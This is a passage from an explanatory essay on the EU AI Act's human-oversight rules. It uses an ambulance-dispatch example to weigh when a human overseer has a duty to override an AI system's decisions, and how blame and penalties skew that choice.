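The European Union's AI Act will require some organisations to give people the power to override. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the Act's provision on human oversight, providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
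- stay aware of the tendency to rely on its output too much
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output, in any particular situation
- intervene in its operation, or stop it with a button or similar procedure that leaves it in a safe state.

The last requirement takes some planning. An ambulance scheduler might switch to sending the nearest crew until dispatchers could take over, since a blank screen would hardly be a safe state during a major incident.

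The oversight must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The article does not generally require a person to approve each decision, so it seems to allow a system to act freely within fixed limits. It is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces from a distance: two competent people must separately confirm a match before the organisation acts on it, although the law can make exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

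These rules do not apply yet. According to the law firm Cooley, the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, extended the deadlines for high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into regulated products under Annex I. Annex III includes software for dispatching emergency services, so the earlier date would apply to an ambulance scheduler that meets the Act's definition of an AI system.

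### Does a power to override imply a duty to use it?

Article 14 does not specify when an overseer should use these powers. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, has a clearer duty. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, as it stood in May 2026 before the Omnibus, a deployer must suspend a high-risk system if it has reason to think that using it as instructed may present a risk as the Act defines it. It must also inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay. This duty does not oblige a dispatcher to override every choice that looks worse than her own.

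There is a good moral argument that an ambulance dispatcher sometimes has a duty to override the computer's choice of crew. If she knows that the nearer crew is free and lets a patient in cardiac arrest wait for the farther one, she can't excuse herself by saying that the computer chose it. The power to override also does little to protect patients if dispatchers are never required to use it.

But it would be a mistake to require an overseer to override the software whenever she disagrees with it. In the earlier example, an overseer who was right 75% of the time was right in only a quarter of her disagreements with the software. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* reports a similar concern that people treat human oversight as a cure-all, even though humans are not always the best judges of an AI system's decisions.

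Blame can also push people to override too often. When *L* is 5, the dispatcher should leave the decision alone. But suppose her managers impose a penalty worth 5 points if she lets a bad decision stand, and none if she makes a bad override. Her gain from a correct override is now 15 instead of 10. The left side of the formula rises to 10.5 − 3 = 7.5, which is more than 6, so she steps in. If her managers penalised only bad overrides, she would let too many bad decisions through.

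A strict duty makes more sense at the fixed limits, with room for judgement inside them. The overseer would still have to pay attention and report suspected faults, but nobody would punish her for a reasonable decision that turned out badly. She would also need enough time and information to act. European Commission rules in Article 26 require deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Herrmann adds that many employees will dare to reject an AI system's decision only if their organisation backs them.

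So for a cardiac arrest, the dispatcher must send the nearest crew. In the opening case, where both crews would arrive within twelve minutes, she may accept the longer trip.
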